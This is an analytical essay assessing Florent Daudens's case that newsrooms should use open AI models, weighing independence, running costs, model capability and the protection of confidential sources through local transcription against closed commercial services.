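# Florent Daudens's case for open-source AI in newsrooms

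## Florent Daudens and how he presents the choice between open and closed AI

Florent Daudens is a former Canadian newsroom manager who argues that news organisations should build on open AI models, which they can download, run and adapt, and rely less on closed products such as ChatGPT. Newsrooms use AI models to transcribe interviews, translate articles, sort documents and draft summaries. Few publishers can afford to train a large model, so nearly all of them use models made by others, and the terms on which they get those models matter. Daudens says open models keep newsrooms independent of technology companies, cost less, protect confidential sources, and let journalists inspect the systems they use. Publishers who prefer closed products say that these are more capable and that the supplier maintains them.

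Daudens moved from France to Montréal at 18 and worked as a general reporter and data journalist before going into management. He was managing editor of the daily *Le Devoir* and later ran the international, political and newsgathering teams at CBC/Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, according to his University of Toronto instructor profile, *Florent Daudens*. In April 2024 he joined Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, as press lead. He has since co-founded Mizal AI, a startup offering "production agents" for media companies, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026). An agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. Neither page names the models behind Mizal's agents, so his current business doesn't show whether open models are good enough to sell to publishers.

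### Open, closed, local and hosted

The debate runs two questions together: who may have a copy of the model, and whose computer it runs on.

Open and closed models differ first in who can have a copy. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through an app or a paid interface. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) reports, for example, that the news site Axios has a customised version of ChatGPT that helps reporters write specific public-records requests, which agencies are less likely to refuse or delay. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Digiday's *The case for and against open-source large language models* (2023) describes how AppliedXL, a company that sells real-time information, fine-tuned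 two such models, Llama 2 and Falcon, by training them further on its own examples. The company then worked with the health news site STAT to build a tool that picks noteworthy updates out of clinical trial data and drafts a report on each.

Daudens often uses "open source" both for models that are open source in the strict sense and for models that only have open weights. In *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, the McGill University researchers Paris, Guo and Moon advise journalists to keep the term "open-source AI" for models whose makers release the code and training data as well as the weights, such as OLMo, or that meet the definition of the Open Source Initiative, a standards body. They recommend "open weights" for Llama 3 or DeepSeek R1. A data desk could search OLMo's training texts for its own articles, but it could not do this with Llama 3.

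The other question is where the model runs. Daudens's favourite example of local use is Whisper Web, a transcription tool that his Hugging Face colleague Joshua Lochner adapted from OpenAI's open-weight speech model Whisper. The tool downloads the weights to the reporter's computer, and the reporter can then transcribe an interview offline. A hosted model runs on another company's servers and receives the user's material over the network. Closed models normally work this way, but open-weight ones can too. For example, Daudens published instructions on Hugging Face, under the username fdaudens, for a news research agent that searches headlines, pulls full articles and writes summaries with links. He advertised it as needing no local setup. The agent uses GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Hugging Face, so a newsroom that follows his instructions still sends its queries to another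 company's servers.

### Power, specialised tools and building

Daudens gave his fullest account of the choice between open and closed AI in about November 2024, in the Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*. Asked how Hugging Face makes money, he began with its mission, which he described as fighting the concentration of power in AI. He reasoned that healthy competition is important because the largest models take enormous capital and computing power, and because the technology will change so much in daily life. In this view, a newsroom's choice of model is a small part of a contest over who controls AI. In a later interview, Mozilla's *At Hugging Face, a former journalist helps make AI more accessible*, he applied the point to newsrooms, calling open source the best way to stay independent from tech companies.

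He also objects to using consumer products for journalism. He told the Reuters Institute that journalism is a specialisation and needs specialised tools, and he compared using one big model for everything to taking a sledgehammer to a nut. He suggests that newsrooms find a small model suited to the task and fine-tune it. In his example, a newsroom that wants search-friendly headlines collects the best headlines it has written and uploads them to AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool that only requires the user to choose a model and supply the data. The newsroom then owns the resulting model, which suggests headlines for new articles.

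This is a good argument against using an off-the-shelf chatbot for every job, but a weaker one against closed models, because publishers build specialised tools with those too. Le Monde's editors put their translation style book into ChatGPT models to speed up the paper's English edition. The Seattle Times has an assistant, built on ChatGPT Enterprise, that scores potential advertisers against criteria the paper wrote. Both examples come from OpenAI's own selection of success stories, which includes no failures and no comparison with open models, but they show that a tool can be specialised without being open. They differ from Daudens's headline model in that the publishers don't own the underlying model. His argument against consumer products therefore supports open models only when combined with his argument for independence.

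Daudens's most warmly repeated advice is that journalists should build things. He told Mozilla that AI-assisted coding has made this easier, and that the only way to understand what agents can and cannot do is to try making one. He advised small newsrooms without a developer to describe the page or tool they want in ordinary words and let the model write a first version of the code. He himself built a plugin that calls Hugging Face models from inside a Google spreadsheet, so that reporters can sort comments for moderation or pull names out of documents for an investigation.

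By February 2026, when he was at Mizal, his emphasis had moved from the individual journalist to the industry. In Twipe's *Value Creation in the Age of AI* (2026), he urged publishers to share code and study each other's work: "You can compete on journalism, but not on the plumbing." He guessed that they seldom do because many see AI as a competitive advantage to guard, and because the industry's technical skills are too low for people to feel they have much to share. Again, the advice is sound, but it doesn't settle whether to use an open or closed model. Puerto Rico's Centro de Periodismo Investigativo built a translation workflow on ChatGPT, which runs on a closed model, and Enlace Latino North Carolina then adapted the workflow to launch its first English-language newsletter.

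### His interest in the matter

Daudens made most of these statements as part of his job at Hugging Face. He told the Reuters Institute that his role was to help journalists understand open-source AI, put them in touch with the company's researchers, and help newsrooms use the platform. He said most of what Hugging Face offers is free, including downloading models, and that its income comes from companies. They pay for expert help in developing their own AI infrastructure, for computing hardware, and for the Enterprise Hub, a private version of the platform. He put the company's value at $4.5 billion, said it had been profitable in the latest quarter, and presented its wide spread of investors as a guarantee of neutrality.

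That money probably doesn't come from newsrooms. Daudens said the Enterprise Hub was for teams with several hundred AI developers, which hardly any news organisation has. Hugging Face more likely gains in reputation, since the journalists who learn to use it also write about it. Daudens has a more direct interest at Mizal, where he now sells publishers some of the infrastructure he would like them to stop competing on. These interests are a reason to check his claims, though they don't make the claims wrong. Some are easy to check. For example, anyone can disconnect from the internet and see whether Whisper Web keeps transcribing.

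Daudens worked for Hugging Face, but he is not a purist about open AI. Two of the models he recommends, Whisper and GPT-OSS, come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His list of interesting newsroom projects included The Washington Post's AI search feature and New York Times investigations that sifted thousands of hours of video meetings, and he did not mention whether the models involved were open. He told Mozilla that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools, could unlock a new layer of the open web. MCP belonged to Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, until the company donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded. News Corp uses this open standard to let OpenAI's closed models query its company data. Daudens's enthusiasm for MCP suggests that he is more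 willing to combine open and closed technology than his slogans imply.

### The case for closed models

In 2023, when Llama 2 was new, the case for closed models was mostly about quality. David Caswell, who advises publishers on AI, told Digiday that he had seen nothing remotely close to GPT-4 in general capability. He compared publishers who wanted to run their own models with the news organisations that once wanted their own cloud and ended up renting Amazon's. Renn Turiano of the newspaper group Gannett added that open models came without a service agreement, which left the publisher on its own. Both men's arguments are still relevant, though GPT-4 is long out of date.

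At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, still trail the best closed ones by some months. How much this matters to a newsroom depends on the job. Transcribing a clear recording, tagging articles by subject or suggesting a headline takes one step, and an editor can check the result at a glance, so the output of a slightly worse model needs slightly more correction. In work with many steps, errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a fifty-step task cleanly about 60% of the time. At 97% accuracy per step, that drops to about 22%. These estimates are crude because real agents catch some of their own errors, but they show why the gap should matter most for research agents, for writing software, and for jobs like the Associated Press's use of OpenAI's technology to turn thousands of Supreme Court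 filings into searchable, structured information.

For a newsroom that wants to run its models locally, the gap is wider than those few months suggest, because the most capable open-weight models are huge. Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TsunamIA's *le hack qui a secoué Hugging Face, Kimi K3 sous accusation*, a French newsletter that calls it the largest open model yet. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. SmolVLM, a small model for text and images that Daudens praised in 2024 for performing well for its size, has under two billion parameters and would fit on a laptop, needing about one gigabyte at the same compression. Newsrooms that want the most capable open models will therefore mostly rent them from a host, which may run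 short of capacity. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch, demand had filled Moonshot's processors and the company had suspended new subscriptions.

Support may matter more to publishers than capability, and a downloaded model comes with a licence but no help desk. In WAN-IFRA's *How dmg media is building an AI foundational layer for the newsroom* (2026), Chris Clemo, director of innovation at the Daily Mail's publisher, dmg media, explained that the company had working prototypes but no way to integrate them into its technical systems. To get past that point, it joined an accelerator programme that WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, runs with OpenAI. Publishers also benefit from contracts, because they can hold the other party to a signed agreement. Gannett's deal with the AI company Cohere, for example, let Gannett keep ownership and control of the content it licensed.

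Turiano's complaint is less decisive than it was, though, because publishers can also buy help with open models. Hugging Face sells it, and AppliedXL did its fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud service. Upkeep is an argument against running models on one's own machines, whoever made them. But a newsroom that pays a host to run its open model and a consultant to maintain it is again a technology company's customer. It keeps only one part of the independence Daudens argues for, the right to move the same weights to another host.

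### Either-or

Journalists also influence how the public sees this choice. To study their role, Paris and colleagues searched six newspapers for articles on AI openness published between January 2020 and March 2025. They kept the 223 articles with at least one sentence wholly about the subject, of which 104 came from four American papers, 65 from Le Monde and 54 from China Daily. One of the researchers read them all and sorted the relevant passages into themes.

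The articles used terms loosely. Nearly all the English-language articles (146) called an AI system "open source", and only four used "open weights". Among 92 passages that defined openness, 35 mentioned source code, six mentioned weights and four mentioned data, although the weights are what most of these companies release. One USA Today article called the DeepSeek app completely open source, but the app is proprietary and only the model beneath it is open. More broadly, the researchers found that the coverage treats openness as an either-or matter. Very few articles mentioned degrees of openness or fitted the argument to the type of AI under discussion, and much of the polarised language came from the executives, engineers and officials whom reporters quoted. This broader finding is less firm than the word counts because it rests on a reader's judgement, and six newspapers don't represent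 the world's press.

Daudens is one of the people reporters quote, and he partly fits the pattern. His contrast between consumer products and open models leaves out most publishers in OpenAI's list, which run their own tools on a closed model. Some of the starkest versions of this contrast, however, come from his hosts. In the description of *Florent Daudens*, an episode of the Newsroom Robots podcast, Nikita Roy contrasted big tech's tools with "another world of AI" that might be journalism's best path forward. Daudens himself starts from the task and asks how small a model could handle it, an approach Paris and colleagues rarely found in the newspapers. He can also be exact about terms, and called GPT-OSS "open-weight" in his post on the research agent.

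Treating the choice as either open or closed also makes the risk of harm harder to judge. Forty-four of the 223 articles mentioned the misuse of open models for disinformation, fraud or sexual deepfakes. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them, although researchers still dispute how much extra harm follows. When the Reuters Institute asked Daudens how Hugging Face keeps users within its rules, he pointed to its content policy, moderators, user reports and model cards, in which developers describe a model's training, licence and known biases. Those measures apply to what the platform hosts, but not to copies that people have already downloaded. How much that matters depends on the model, since a freely available generator of fake videos can do far more damage than a program that transcribes interviews.

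## Independence from technology companies, and cost

Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, which is a problem if the model is harmful but protects a newsroom that relies on it. After an editor has downloaded the weights, the copy keeps working even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or retires the model. If a newsroom rents a closed model, the owner can change the price, swap in a version that behaves differently, or close the account. This is the strongest part of Daudens's claim that open source is "the best way to stay independent from tech companies". In his interview with Mozilla, he added that people who build on open source also shape their tools.

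Some newsrooms already worry about losing access to the services they use. *Editorial Independence Means Technological Independence* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes several in Europe that are replacing American office software. Florent Triquet, web developer at the French environmental site Reporterre, feared that a government or company that disliked the site's message could quickly cut off its services. In one precedent, Microsoft deactivated the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions. An outlet that investigates governments has good reason to keep its own copy of anything it cannot work without.

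However, a newsroom can control one layer of an AI tool while depending on outsiders for the rest. The layers include training the model, running the computer it works on, and writing the software that journalists use. Daudens's claim covers all of these, but it holds better for some than for others.

### Makers and hosts

Most of the models Daudens promotes come from large technology companies or startups they finance. Posting as fdaudens in 2025, he praised Google's Gemma 3n, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and noted that Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent. He used Alibaba's Qwen3 to write the scripts for an automated podcast about research papers. A newsroom that downloads one of these models can use that version indefinitely, but it still relies on the same few companies for the next one. This hardly matters for transcription, since a model that handles Danish well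 today will handle it just as well in five years. But a research agent or coding assistant falls behind within months, and the newsroom then needs someone to release a better model on terms it can accept.

Those terms are already changing. A joint report of November 20, 2026, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen found the models cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They argued that Chinese developers, which are running heavy losses with state support, are giving models away to make users dependent and have begun to exploit that dependence. Some new licences require big commercial customers to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered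 limiting foreign use of its best models.

The companies' own evidence is less alarming. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the report by the Indian news agency IANS, Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others. The replacement would take that long because of the work DoorDash has built around the model, and a company replacing a closed model in the same position would face a similar job. DoorDash can at least keep the old model running in the meantime, and a developer usually cannot impose new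 terms on old copies because the common open licences are irrevocable.

A newsroom's own government could still force a switch. If Washington restricted Chinese models, an American publisher might have to stop using one even if its supplier had withdrawn nothing. The chairmen are arguing for the country to build an American alternative, but a publisher choosing a model for long-term use should still take the possibility seriously. GPT-OSS or Gemma would carry less of this risk in the United States, but the publisher would depend on OpenAI or Google for the next release.

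A newsroom also depends on the company that hosts its model. Hugging Face is a commercial platform that had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2026, according to *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Still, a newsroom that runs Daudens's news research agent through Hugging Face can leave more easily than a customer of a closed model. Writing as fdaudens, Daudens pointed out that users of Tiny Agents, another Hugging Face tool, can switch models or hosts, or move to a local model, by editing a short settings file. The newsroom would still have to test the new setup, because hosts may compress the same weights differently, but it would not have to rebuild the tool.

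### Open tools on closed models

When Daudens told Twipe that publishers should not compete "on the plumbing", he meant the software around the model. Publishers can share this software whichever model it uses, and two of the best-known collaborative projects in journalism began with closed models or with money from companies that sell them.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press freedom organisation, built a research assistant called Spinoza with an alliance of French publishers. In RSF's *SpinozAI*, Thibaut Bruttin, the organisation's director general, presented the project as a way for the press to reclaim "technological sovereignty". Journalists from 120 outlets could take part. A reporter types a question about climate change, and the tool rewords it to suit separate databases of scientific reports, laws, public documents and news articles. A search model picks the relevant passages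 from each database. A language model summarises each set, with links to the originals, then merges the summaries and points out where the sources disagree. The model is instructed to report that it has found nothing when the databases hold no answer.

The first prototype used GPT-3.5, a closed language model from OpenAI. RSF's technical partner, the data company Ekimetrics, chose it for its speed, answer quality and low cost at high volumes, after comparing it with GPT-4 and the open models of late 2023. Only the search model was open. RSF assured publishers that their articles would not be processed on OpenAI's servers. But GPT-3.5's weights have never been public, so the extracts it summarised must have gone either to OpenAI or to a partner such as Microsoft.

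RSF's choice of a closed model conflicts with its aims less than it might seem to, because the system was designed so that the model could be replaced. Most of the journalistic work went into the databases, which grew to include 28,450 press articles, and into the instructions, which reporters rewrote with the developers. RSF planned to publish the code on Hugging Face in spring 2025. A newsroom with that code could connect an open model and keep everything else. Spinoza is good evidence for sharing the system around the model. It also shows that in 2023 a team with strong political reasons to choose an open model found a closed one better for the job.

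Technology companies have paid for some of the public code that newsrooms use. The Lenfest Institute, an American non-profit that supports local news, started the Lenfest AI Collaborative in October 2024 with $10 million from OpenAI and Microsoft. The programme has placed full-time AI engineers in 11 news organisations for two years each. At The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of these engineers, Kevin Hoffman, built Dewey, a chatbot that searches the paper's archive back to the 1970s. Engineers at The Baltimore Banner and Chicago Public Media then adapted it for their own organisations, and the code is public, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

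Three newsrooms here share their technical infrastructure much as Daudens recommends, which has become unusual. Klein's *Open Journalism* summarises his research with Ben Welsh on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which found that news organisations' new public projects fell more than 80% from their 2016 peak and that The New York Times published none in 2024. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, who hired two of the Lenfest engineers at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, thinks the revived habit of sharing probably matters more than any of the technology. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026), he also wrote that ProPublica never had to use a particular supplier. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that the original funding gave OpenAI and Microsoft no rights to the newsrooms' articles.

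The money may still create dependence. In September 2026 OpenAI added another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about 5 cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. Matt Boggie, its chief technology and product officer, said he would much rather do such work with credits than "on my own dime". That is sensible, but a newsroom saves nothing by trying an open model while the credits last, and its first AI engineer is designing its systems during those years. When the credits run out, the newsroom will find out whether its tools can run on another model and what they cost at full price.

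### Small models and the headline example

Daudens's argument about cost begins with model size. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment it processes, so a model with one billion parameters needs about a hundredth of the computation of one with a hundred billion. Some large models reduce this computation by using only some of their parameters for each fragment. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, although the computer must still hold all of them in memory. Gemma 3n, by contrast, needs only about two gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Daudens, and runs on an ordinary device.

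Small models know less than large ones and follow complicated instructions less reliably. Fine-tuning compensates by making them good at one job. The training software has the model predict each next word in examples of the work, then adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more likely. Daudens gave the Reuters Institute the example of a model trained on a newsroom's best headlines to suggest search-friendly ones.

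To train a model to suggest headlines for new articles, the newsroom needs the articles as well as their headlines. From headlines alone, the model would learn only how headlines sound. ALCF's *Autotrain*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, an American supercomputing centre, explains that Hugging Face's AutoTrain tool expects a table with a column named "text". Each row could therefore hold an article followed by its headline. Editors also have to decide which headlines were best. If they go by search traffic, they will mostly collect headlines from the year's biggest stories, because traffic depends on the news at least as much as on the wording.

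The newsroom then chooses a model to train. Hugging Face's *Quickstart with Python* uses the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 in its example. Daudens said the newsroom would own the trained model. It would have a file it could keep, copy and run anywhere, but Meta's licence would still apply, and nearly all of the model's ability to use language would come from Meta's training.

Before using the model, the newsroom should test it on articles left out of the training and compare the results with those of an ordinary model given ten good headlines in its prompt. Daudens didn't mention this comparison, but it matters because adding ten examples to a prompt takes minutes. If that works as well, the newsroom has no reason to train a model.

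AutoTrain is now a poor choice. Hugging Face's *AutoTrain documentation* states that the company no longer maintains the tool and will not fix bugs, and it recommends Axolotl, TRL or the Trainer in its Transformers library instead. AutoTrain's appeal was that it required no code, whereas the replacements suit people who are comfortable with configuration files and Python. A newsroom without a developer will therefore find Daudens's advice harder to follow than it was in 2024, even with an AI coding assistant. Newsrooms that have already trained headline models can still use them because they own the weights, but they are not guaranteed an easy way to train the next one.

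### When running a model saves money

Newsrooms can usually download a model for free, but they have to pay to run it. CJR reported that Médor, a Belgian magazine that uses open-source software on principle, had to pay €30,000 to upgrade one internal program. That program wasn't an AI model, but newsrooms that run their own AI also have to pay someone to install it, keep it secure and repair it.

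A closed model costs little to start with and charges for each use. A model on the newsroom's own machine costs about the same every month however little people use it, plus a small amount for each item. The volume at which the two cost the same is:

**monthly volume = fixed monthly cost ÷ (closed price per item − own running cost per item)**

The Inquirer's 5 cents per image is a real price for the closed option, but the other figures here are assumptions. Suppose a suitable machine costs $1,000 a month, and maintaining it takes a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $10,000 a month. The fixed cost is then $3,000 a month. If electricity, storage and repeated runs add 1 cent per image, the newsroom saves 4 cents per image before fixed costs, so it breaks even at 3,000 ÷ 0.04, or 75,000 images a month.

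A third option is to rent an open-weight model from a host. Suppose the host charges 2 cents per image and the arrangement takes $500 of staff time a month. In each case, the staff cost covers only time beyond what the closed model would need.

| Images per month | Closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 | $700 | $3,100 |
| 75,000 | $3,750 | $2,000 | $3,750 |
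| 270,000 | $13,500 | $5,900 | $5,700 |
| 500,000 | $25,000 | $10,500 | $8,000 |

On these assumptions, the closed model is cheapest below about 17,000 images a month, renting an open model is cheapest from there to 250,000, and using the newsroom's own machine is cheapest above that.

Staff time and the closed model's price both have a large effect on the break-even point. Leaving out staff time would make the machine appear to pay for itself at 25,000 images instead of 75,000. If the closed model's price fell to 2.5 cents an image, that point would rise to 200,000. If the open model made mistakes on one extra image in a hundred, and an editor paid $40 an hour spent a minute fixing each, the break-even point would rise from 75,000 to 90,000.

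The saving also depends on whether the work continues. The Inquirer's archive is a single large job, for which $5,700 is much less than $13,500. But if an engineer needed a month to set up the machine, the total would reach $15,700 and the saving would disappear. A newspaper that digitised 270,000 new pages every month would recover the setup cost in about six weeks.

Daudens's example of a model that writes headlines does badly by this measure. A newsroom that publishes 100 articles a day needs about 3,000 headlines a month. Even if its model ran on a computer it already owned and took only $500 of staff time a month, the newsroom would have to save about 17 cents per headline to break even, and a closed model would probably suggest one for around a cent. Saving money is therefore not a good reason to train the model, though there may be others, such as a distinctive house style.

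Whisper Web does much better on cost. It runs on a laptop the reporter already has and needs almost no setup, so the fixed cost is close to zero and it saves money from the first interview. Daudens told the Reuters Institute that it costs the user nothing, which is true apart from the reporter's time. His cost argument therefore works best for small models on existing computers and for very large, steady volumes of simple work, but much of what a medium-sized newsroom does falls between the two.

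### Good Tape

Daudens's best business example is Good Tape, a transcription service that began at the Danish digital newspaper Zetland. Jakob Steinn of Zetland's IT department was experimenting with Whisper while reporters were getting poor results from transcription tools with weak support for Danish, according to The Fix's *Zetland’s tech stack for member-centric journalism* (2024). In the first version, a reporter dropped a recording into a folder and collected the text the next morning. Steinn had expected colleagues to want translation, but they were more interested in transcription. The team then built a web service and rewrote the software that runs Whisper, so that it could transcribe an hour of audio in 45 seconds. The service also attracted customers working in other languages that existing tools handled badly, including Finnish, Croatian and Hebrew.

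In mid-2025, Daudens described Good Tape as the story of how open-source AI created a $3 million business for a news company. Citing an article by Clare Spencer, he gave its annual recurring revenue as $3 million and its users as 2.5 million, of whom only 30–35% were journalists. Tech.eu's *How Danish transcription platform Good Tape grew from a newsroom hack* (2025) had reported the same number of users that April but only $2 million in recurring revenue. By October, the chief executive, Lasse Finderup, told Chowdhry (2025) in an interview in *Good Tape* that revenue had passed $3 million, so Daudens's figure was about right, or a few months early. The number of users is less informative, because revenue averages only $1.20 a year per user, which suggests that most probably pay nothing, and Finderup acknowledged that users in this market leave quickly.

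Good Tape also no longer belongs to a news company. Zetland divested it after it became profitable and brought in millions, according to the notes to Newsroom Robots' *How Zetland turned a newsroom problem into a global AI business*, an interview with Zetland's chief executive, Tav Klitgaard. The newspaper made money from an open model by starting a software company and then divesting it, which few newsrooms can hope to repeat.

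The case is better evidence for independence. Zetland didn't need OpenAI's permission to build on Whisper and paid it no per-recording fee. When Good Tape added summaries, it ran a language model on its own systems instead of connecting to ChatGPT, and Finderup told Tech.eu that this delayed the feature by four months. He later said he believed the model was Meta's Llama 3.3, but that it might be a different one the following week. Good Tape depends on other companies to release good models, but not on any one of them to keep its service running.

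Good Tape's customers, by contrast, upload recordings to a hosted service, and the company sets the price and runs the model. Good Tape promises subscribers that it will use only EU-based subcontractors and offers larger clients a guaranteed level of service, but it doesn't give customers its system to run themselves. They could use Whisper directly instead, since it is still free to download, but they would lose the audio clean-up, speaker labels and editing page, which are much of what they pay for.

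## Protecting confidential sources by running models locally

Unlike Good Tape, Whisper Web keeps the recording on the reporter's own computer, which is why Daudens recommends it for interviews. The reporter opens a web page, and the browser downloads the weights of a Whisper model and the code that runs it. Whisper WebGPU, a similar page that Daudens also recommends, loads a small model with 73 million parameters, a download of about 200 megabytes that the browser keeps for later visits. The reporter can then disconnect from the internet and choose an audio file, which the computer transcribes. Daudens told the Reuters Institute that this makes the process "fully confidential".

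He is right about the transcription itself, because the page cannot send the recording to anyone while the computer is offline. A cautious newsroom can also run a copy of the page on its own machine, using the commands Lochner (xenova on GitHub) gives in *Whisper Web*. But the interview can still end up on another company's computers if the reporter records it on a phone that copies voice memos to the cloud, or later pastes the transcript into ChatGPT for a summary.

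### Daudens's essay on chatbot records

Daudens described the wider risk in an essay published on Hugging Face, *What if Your AI Conversations Become Public?* (2025). He had asked ChatGPT to print what it had stored about him. The reply listed projects he had worked on that spring, the programming tools he used, his average message length, the country he was in and his type of phone. He was writing for chatbot users in general, but a similar list about a reporter could do more damage because it might name the company or official at the centre of an unpublished investigation.

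Daudens advised readers to assume that every conversation is permanent, to read a service's terms, and to ask whether they would post the same text on LinkedIn. He suggested that anyone who has to use a cloud service first remove identifying details, for example by changing "Acme Corp" to "Company A". Running a model on one's own laptop is safer, and he uses a program called LM Studio to do this.

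Daudens acknowledged that anonymisation gets weaker with repeated use. Ten questions about "Company A" may reveal its industry, its town and the month its finance director resigned, which together fit only one company. Audio is much harder to anonymise, because a reporter can't easily cut a source's name from an hour of speech before transcribing it, and the voice may identify the source anyway. For interviews, running the model locally is therefore the most useful part of his advice.

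The essay's description of HuggingChat, Hugging Face's own chatbot, is out of date. Daudens praised it for sharing conversations with no one, not even the makers of the models, though he admitted he was biased. Hugging Face has since relaunched the service so that other companies run the models. In *HuggingChat Omni*, a staff member, victor, told a user who asked whether it was still private that this would depend on the providers, which users can switch on or off. According to Hugging Face's *Privacy* notice for the service, dated September 2025, the company does not store messages when it passes them on, but outside providers are responsible for their own handling of data. HuggingChat also keeps a history of conversations until the user deletes them. Although its software is open source, a reporter who uses it still has to trust at least two companies.

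Daudens's own news research agent sends material to even more companies, up to four. In the instructions he published on Hugging Face, the reporter's question goes through Hugging Face to Fireworks, a hosting company that runs GPT-OSS. If the agent needs to search, it sends the search terms to a service called Serper. Langfuse, a logging service, then records the question and the answer so the developer can look for errors. Sharing this much is harmless when summarizing the day's headlines, but unwise when checking a tip about a named official.

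Because GPT-OSS is open-weight, a newsroom could move the model to its own machine and remove the logging. This would prevent most of these leaks, but not those through searches. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that a local model connected to web search can still pass data to third parties. If it is unclear whether a tool runs locally, the guide suggests trying it offline.

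### One interview, three ways

Suppose a nurse tells a reporter that her hospital is hiding infections, and the reporter promises not to name her. The reporter has an hour of audio and needs a transcript.

| | Consumer cloud service | Business contract with no data retention | Local transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a copy | The reporter, the company and possibly its subcontractors | The reporter, and the provider while it processes the audio | The reporter |
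| Who could be ordered to hand it over | Anyone in the row above | The reporter or newsroom; the provider should have no recording left | The reporter or newsroom |
| What remains exposed | The audio and transcript on the company's servers, and the reporter's devices | Anything the contract doesn't cover, and the reporter's devices | The reporter's devices and backups |

Of these options, the consumer service protects the nurse least. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit that builds security tools for journalists, asked more than 50 journalists which transcription services they liked and examined the four they named most often: Descript, Otter.ai, Rev and Trint. All four encrypt recordings, but each company can technically access the audio it stores. None publishes a transparency report, so customers can't tell how often the companies give recordings to the police or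 the courts. Otter trains its software on recordings after separating them from customers' names and email addresses. Rev also trains on customers' data unless they opt out.

People may listen to the recording too. Rev has more than 60,000 freelance transcribers, who sign confidentiality agreements. In 2019, one of them told the website OneZero about hearing a journalist address a prisoner by name throughout an interview and then promise to keep parts of it anonymous. The nurse's reporter could avoid this by choosing automatic transcription, but the company would still have the recording.

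A business contract with zero data retention can remove most of that exposure. Willing (2026) explained in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that under this arrangement, a provider processes the customer's data in real time and discards it immediately. If the hospital's lawyers later obtained an order against the provider, it would have no recording to give them. But the newsroom can't verify the deletion, and it has to check the terms for exceptions. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, some features may still store data even under zero retention. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention*, the company also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. That exception wouldn't affect the nurse, but a reporter investigating child abuse should know about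 it.

Local transcription gives the nurse the best protection because no outside company has the audio. A court can still order the reporter to produce the recording, but the reporter promised the nurse confidentiality and can refuse or fight the order. A transcription company has made the nurse no promise and has much less reason to resist.

### Training and court orders

Many people worry that a chatbot will learn a secret from one user and repeat it to another. Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King compared 28 privacy documents from six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), all six use consumers' chats for training by default, some keep them indefinitely, and some let employees or contractors read them. The documents show what the companies may do with chats, but not how often they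 do it. Training is usually switched off for business accounts.

The journalism lecturer Paul Bradshaw (2026), in *How to judge (and minimise) the risk of using sensitive information*, found no publicly documented case of a chatbot revealing one user's uploaded document to another. Training combines each document with an enormous amount of other text, so one more memo about Microsoft's hiring would barely change a model's answers. A list of a sexual predator's victims is riskier, because the model may have seen almost nothing else about those people, and the same is true of the nurse. Even so, an invented answer would look much like a true one, and whoever asked would have no document to prove it. A stored recording of the nurse's voice is a much greater danger than such an answer.

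Courts can demand any data a provider has stored. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order was narrower than Daudens described in his essay, where he wrote that it covered all chatbot conversations. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected users as those on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and developers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and the education version were exempt. The general duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but in October OpenAI still held some logs from April to September.

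The exemptions support the case for contracts, but mainly for publishers large enough to negotiate them. A freelancer on the Plus plan or a small newsroom on Team was not exempt. Now that the order has ended, OpenAI's normal policy is to erase a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless the law requires otherwise. Treating every chat as permanent is still a good habit, but Daudens was wrong to say that chats are permanent.

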